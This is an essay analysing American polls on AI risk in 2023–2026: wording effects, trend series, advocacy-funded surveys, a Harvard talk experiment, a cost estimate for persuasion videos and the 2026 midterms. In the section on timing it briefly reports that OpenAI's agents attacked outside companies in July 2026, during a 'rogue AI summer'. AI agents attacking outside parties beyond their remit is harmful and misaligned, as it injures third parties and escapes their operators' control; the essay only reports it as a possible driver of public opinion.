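David Sacks blamed the campaigns for Americans' distrust of AI. Polls can test that claim, but only if the reader distinguishes between awareness, worry, priority and action. Awareness means having come across the idea that AI could cause a catastrophe, and worry means being troubled by it. Priority means ranking it above other problems, and action means voting, giving money or writing to a lawmaker because of it. A person can easily worry about extinction when a pollster brings it up and not think about it otherwise.

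### How the question changes the answer

Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, without suggesting answers. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows that no more than 1% named the "advancement of computers/technology" in any month from March to September 2026. AI has no category of its own, so Gallup may have counted some complaints about it under jobs, but that category never exceeded 3%. By contrast, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Someone who thinks the chance of this is one in a thousand could still honestly say they are concerned about it.

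People can think AI is likely to cause human extinction without treating it as a top political issue. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken in May and June. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Since 25% thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, only about 2% held both views. Most of the voters who prioritised AI must therefore have had some other reason. The title is a little unfair, because a voter whose top two issues are rent and healthcare may still care about extinction.

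Surveys measure concern about AI in different ways. The Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group, asks people to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, and counts those who mention AI, robots or computers. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited, so the concern it records could be about anything from extinction to poor customer service.

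| What the pollster asked about | Pollster, 2026 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The country's most important problem | Gallup, September | 1% said computers or technology |
| The voter's top two issues | The Argument, May–June | 6% included AI |
| Whether AI will make humanity extinct | The Argument, May–June | 27% thought it likely |
| Three possible causes of extinction | Existential Risk Observatory, summer | 34% named AI |
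| Feelings about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center, June | 52% more concerned than excited |
| A potential threat to human survival | Quinnipiac University, September | 73% concerned |

Questions that look almost identical can also produce very different results. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo News survey from October 2025 in which 53% of 1,770 adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. That is nearly twice the 27% that The Argument reported for extinction, and the gap is too large for sampling error to explain.

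People are more likely to say they fear a danger when a survey names it. In April 2023 YouGov found that 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race in general, but 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it and 46% that AI would. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end humanity should also be concerned about the end of humanity. AI ranked fifth of the nine threats YouGov listed, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change.

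### What repeated polls show

Because wording matters so much, a trend is informative only if the pollster keeps asking the same question. Our World in Data notes that long-running, comparable opinion data on AI is rare, but a few useful series exist. YouGov has asked several times how concerned people are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives the result from late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives two later ones. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) describes yearly surveys with Bentley University about whether AI does more harm than good. Gallup, Quinnipiac University (2026) and Pew Research Center (*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026) have all asked whether AI will reduce the number of jobs.

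| Answer | Pollster | Results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More concerned than excited | Pew Research Center | 37% (November 2021), 38% (December 2022), 52% (July–August 2023), 51% (August 2024), 50% (June 2025), 52% (June 2026, 3,488 people) |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov | 46% (April 2023, 20,810 people), 36% (November–December 2024, 1,110 people), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025, 1,112 people) |
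| AI does more harm than good | Gallup | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| AI will mean fewer jobs | Gallup | 73% (2025), 79% (2026) |
| AI will mean fewer jobs | Pew Research Center | 64% (August 2024), 71% (June 2026) |
| AI will mean fewer jobs | Quinnipiac University | 56% (April 2025), 70% (March 2026) |

In Pew's series, general concern jumped by 14 points in the first months of 2023 and was at the same level three years later. Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021, but not in December 2022. Between 2023 and 2026, however, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64.

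Worry about extinction, by contrast, stood at 46% in April 2023, fell ten points by late 2024, and was rising again by June 2025. Critics suspected that the first 2023 poll had primed people by mentioning "profound risks to society and humanity" just before the question, so YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 people. It mentioned those risks only after the question and let people answer that extinction from AI was impossible. The result was again 46%. Answers to Gallup's question about harm and good show a similar dip and recovery.

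The latest YouGov figures, in *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, show that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026. The share of conservatives hardly changed, moving from 45% to 44%, although campaigners had worked hard to recruit them and had allies such as Steve Bannon.

### Polls that campaigners paid for

The trends above come from independent pollsters. Advocacy groups also pay for polls, and they choose the questions and decide whether to publish the results. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, had YouGov ask 1,001 voters about the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Seventy percent agreed. Respondents could agree without giving anything up, and the statement mentions no other use for the money or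 attention that reducing the risk would require.

Groups close to the movement sometimes publish discouraging results. Elsey and Moss, of the research group Rethink Priorities, found in 2023 that American adults would favour regulation and even a pause on some AI development, but estimated that most did not actively worry about AI's negative effects.

The Existential Risk Observatory's series is the most useful of the advocacy polls because its question doesn't mention AI. The share of people who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in summer 2026. Each survey had 300 participants, so the rise from 12% to 15% could easily be chance, but the last rise, of ten points, has a margin of error of about seven points. That margin assumes a random sample, but the participants came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys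 for money, and they may well hear more about AI than most people.

Readers of Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* objected that someone may know the argument about AI and still think three other causes of human extinction are more likely. They also pointed out that one person may consider their third choice almost impossible while another considers theirs probable. The group accepted both points but doubted that they made much difference, and it calls its method rough. The direction of the trend is more reliable than any single percentage.

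### Does extinction still rank last?

The Seismic Foundation says people rank existential risk last among their concerns about AI. Its clearest published evidence is in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, they picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Jobs came first, children also did well, and existential risk came last overall, though it was fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

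This method makes people choose between messages, so it is good at separating ones that would all score highly if rated one by one. It can't show whether any message changed someone's mind. Each theme also had only three messages, so one bad message could greatly lower its score. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one message about an AI therapist, and without that message it scored average.

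The low ranking also depends on asking people to choose. Trippenbach and colleagues cite several polls, including Seismic's own, in which about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. In Seismic's June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, 60% worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about jobs. Losing control therefore worried roughly as many people as the themes that are supposed to outrank it, though it is a milder idea than extinction.

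Polls from 2026 only partly confirm the ranking. A YouGov survey, apparently from early that year, found that 84% of respondents were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83% about privacy and 79% about children's development, but only 41% about a technology ending the human race. That fits Seismic's result, although the survey asked about technology in general.

By September the gap may have narrowed. Quinnipiac's 73% is much higher than 41%, but "could potentially threaten" is a weaker claim than "will cause the end". When Quinnipiac made people choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted development slowed, not stopped. Seismic could find out whether extinction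 has moved up by repeating its October test with the same 18 messages.

### What happens when people hear a warning

An experiment can show whether a warning changes minds, which an ordinary poll can't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is the best recent example involving a live event. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about his book. He then discussed it for about 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed the same anonymous survey before and after.

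The survey asked people how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change, because people chose from seven broad bands and the median answer moved up by only one band. Of those surveyed, 29 people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same.

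| Knowledge of the subject beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, which is encouraging for campaigners because most of the public are newcomers. But these people had chosen to attend an evening event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their average estimate was already far above the 5% median that AI researchers gave in 2023. There was no control group. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have been unimpressed by the event. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author. The second survey came straight after the event, so nobody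 knows whether the six-point change lasted.

Hoes and Gilardi's much larger experiments did have control groups, and extinction headlines had a small effect there too. The Existential Risk Observatory has also tested warnings on American and Dutch readers. It reports that people who are aware of the risk, and some who aren't, often support strong measures such as a government-mandated pause. This is only a correlation, and people who like regulation may pay more attention to warnings. Any effect of a warning may also fade, as it did in the studies of climate films.

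### Which causes fit the timing?

If a campaign and a frightening event happen in the same month and concern rises, a poll can't show which of them was responsible. But for each possible cause, researchers can work out when they would expect concern to rise and among whom.

The release of ChatGPT best fits the jump in concern in early 2023. It changed the public's idea of AI all at once, and answers to Pew's question about daily life would reflect that. The pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement fall in the same eight months, so they may have contributed. But they should have had the most effect on worry about extinction, which had fallen by late 2024, so any surge they caused in that worry didn't last. The worry might have fallen further without the campaigns, but no poll can show that.

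Fear of job losses may help explain the later rise in concern among young adults. The share of people expecting job losses rose 14 points between April 2025 and March 2026 in Quinnipiac's polls, and among adults under 30 it rose from 62% to 75% in a year in Gallup's surveys. At first, people seem to have feared for other people's jobs. In YouGov's polls from July 2023 to June 2025, the share of workers concerned about losing their own job or some of their hours to AI stayed at about 35%.

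Opposition to data centres seems to be separate from concern about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the best evidence, because it surveyed the same 1,241 people in February–March and again in June–July 2026. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who expected AI's effect on the country to be negative went from 41.9% to 39.5%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

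The second round of that survey ended on 19 July, just before OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked outside companies, and Pew's latest survey was in June. Neither survey can show the effect of the attack, or of the warnings from Jacob Coxon and company heads that September.

| Possible cause | When concern should rise | What the polls show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Early 2023, among almost everyone | Pew Research Center: up 14 points |
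| The open letters | Spring 2023, mostly about extinction | YouGov: high in April 2023, ten points lower by late 2024 |
| MIRI's book, *The AI Doc*, paid videos and advertising | From mid-2025 | General concern flat to June 2026, but more people name AI as a cause of extinction |
| Fear for jobs | Gradually, mostly among the young | Fits 2025 and 2026 well |
| Data-centre costs | Early 2026, about local building | Annenberg Public Policy Center: local opposition up 12 points, views of AI unchanged |
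| Rogue AI agents | After July 2026 | High worry in September, but few comparable polls from just before |
| Company leaders' and employees' warnings | September 2026 | The polls can't separate these from the attack |

The best evidence that the campaigns of 2025 and 2026 raised public concern is the Observatory's finding that the share of people who mention AI unprompted rose from 15% to 34%, as campaigners warning of extinction would hope. But the Observatory itself suspects that faster AI progress and the media attention of the "rogue AI summer" caused the rise. The rise YouGov measured, from 37% to 43%, also came between March and June 2025, before MIRI's book, *The AI Doc* and the big advertising campaigns. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter and the statement on extinction. Searches picked up in late August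 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots.

On this evidence, Sacks is probably wrong about general distrust of AI. Most of it appeared in the months after ChatGPT's release, and it did not grow as the campaigns gained funding. The campaigns may have had more influence on how people interpreted the events of 2026. Someone who had already heard the argument about losing control of AI would more easily see the attack by OpenAI's agents as an early example. Even this influence is hard to reconcile with the lack of change among conservatives, unless party loyalty mattered more than the argument.

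Campaigners could get better evidence by comparing states where they advertise with states where they don't. The Future of Life Institute started its advertising in five states. It could have paid an independent pollster to ask the same questions in those states and in five similar ones, before and after the advertising ran. A difference in how the two groups' answers changed would have been hard to attribute to ChatGPT or Coxon, which reached all ten states.

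### From views to changed minds

The following calculation is an illustration, and apart from the view count its inputs are guesses. It starts with the 1.8 million views of the SciShow episode that ControlAI sponsored:

Lasting changes = views × *u* × *w* × *n* × *p* × *r*

The last column shows how the answer changes when one input moves across its range and the others keep their middle values.

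| Input | Low | Middle | High | Lasting changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *u*, different people per view | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1,080 to 1,620 |
| *w*, share who reach the warning | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 864 to 2,016 |
| *n*, share not already worried | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1,152 to 1,728 |
| *p*, share of those whom it persuades | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 360 to 7,200 |
| *r*, share still persuaded after three months | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 360 to 3,600 |

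With the middle values, 360,000 people who weren't worried hear the warning, 7,200 of them become worried, and 1,440 are still worried three months later. At 3 cents a view, each lasting change would cost about $37.50.

The result depends most on the share of viewers persuaded, varying twentyfold across the range for that share, and second most on how long the effect lasts. Nobody has measured either for a video about AI risk.

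The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so moving a national poll by one point takes 2.7 million lasting changes of opinion. At the middle values of *p* and *r*, that would require 1,875 videos as popular as this one and cost about $101 million. If both were at the top of their ranges, 150 videos would be enough, at a cost of $8.1 million, roughly the most that the Future of Life Institute planned to spend on its whole campaign. If both were at the bottom, the cost would be $1.6 billion. These estimates assume that every viewer is an American adult, that nobody watches two of the videos, and that viewers persuade nobody else. The first two assumptions make the videos look more effective than they are, and the third makes them look less effective.

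### The November 2026 midterms

Elections measure action only crudely, because people vote for a candidate with views on many issues. Before the midterms, The Argument's political data director, Lakshya Jain, compared AI to abortion. Polls had not shown how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened, and then opinion moved fast. By that comparison, the share of people who ranked AI among their top issues, then 6%, could grow quickly once people felt AI's effects. Jain also thought that anyone who claimed to know AI's political implications was lying.

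Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes AI as a newly prominent issue that candidates of both parties campaigned on. They talked about job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Jobs and children were also the subjects that did best in Seismic's test.

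Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) reported that pro-safety campaign groups did well and the AI industry's groups did poorly, but that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Transformer is close to the safety movement, so its finding that AI had a limited effect on votes is more convincing than the same finding would be from an opponent. The groups' success is harder to interpret, because a group can achieve a good record by backing candidates who would have won anyway, and a wide victory for one party includes many such candidates. A fairer test would compare each candidate the groups supported with candidates of the same party in similar districts whom the groups neither supported nor opposed.

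Ballot measures are better evidence of action, because people vote on the question itself, but they don't reveal voters' motives. Judging by Annenberg's figures, someone who votes against a data centre seems more likely to be thinking about the electricity bill than about superintelligence.
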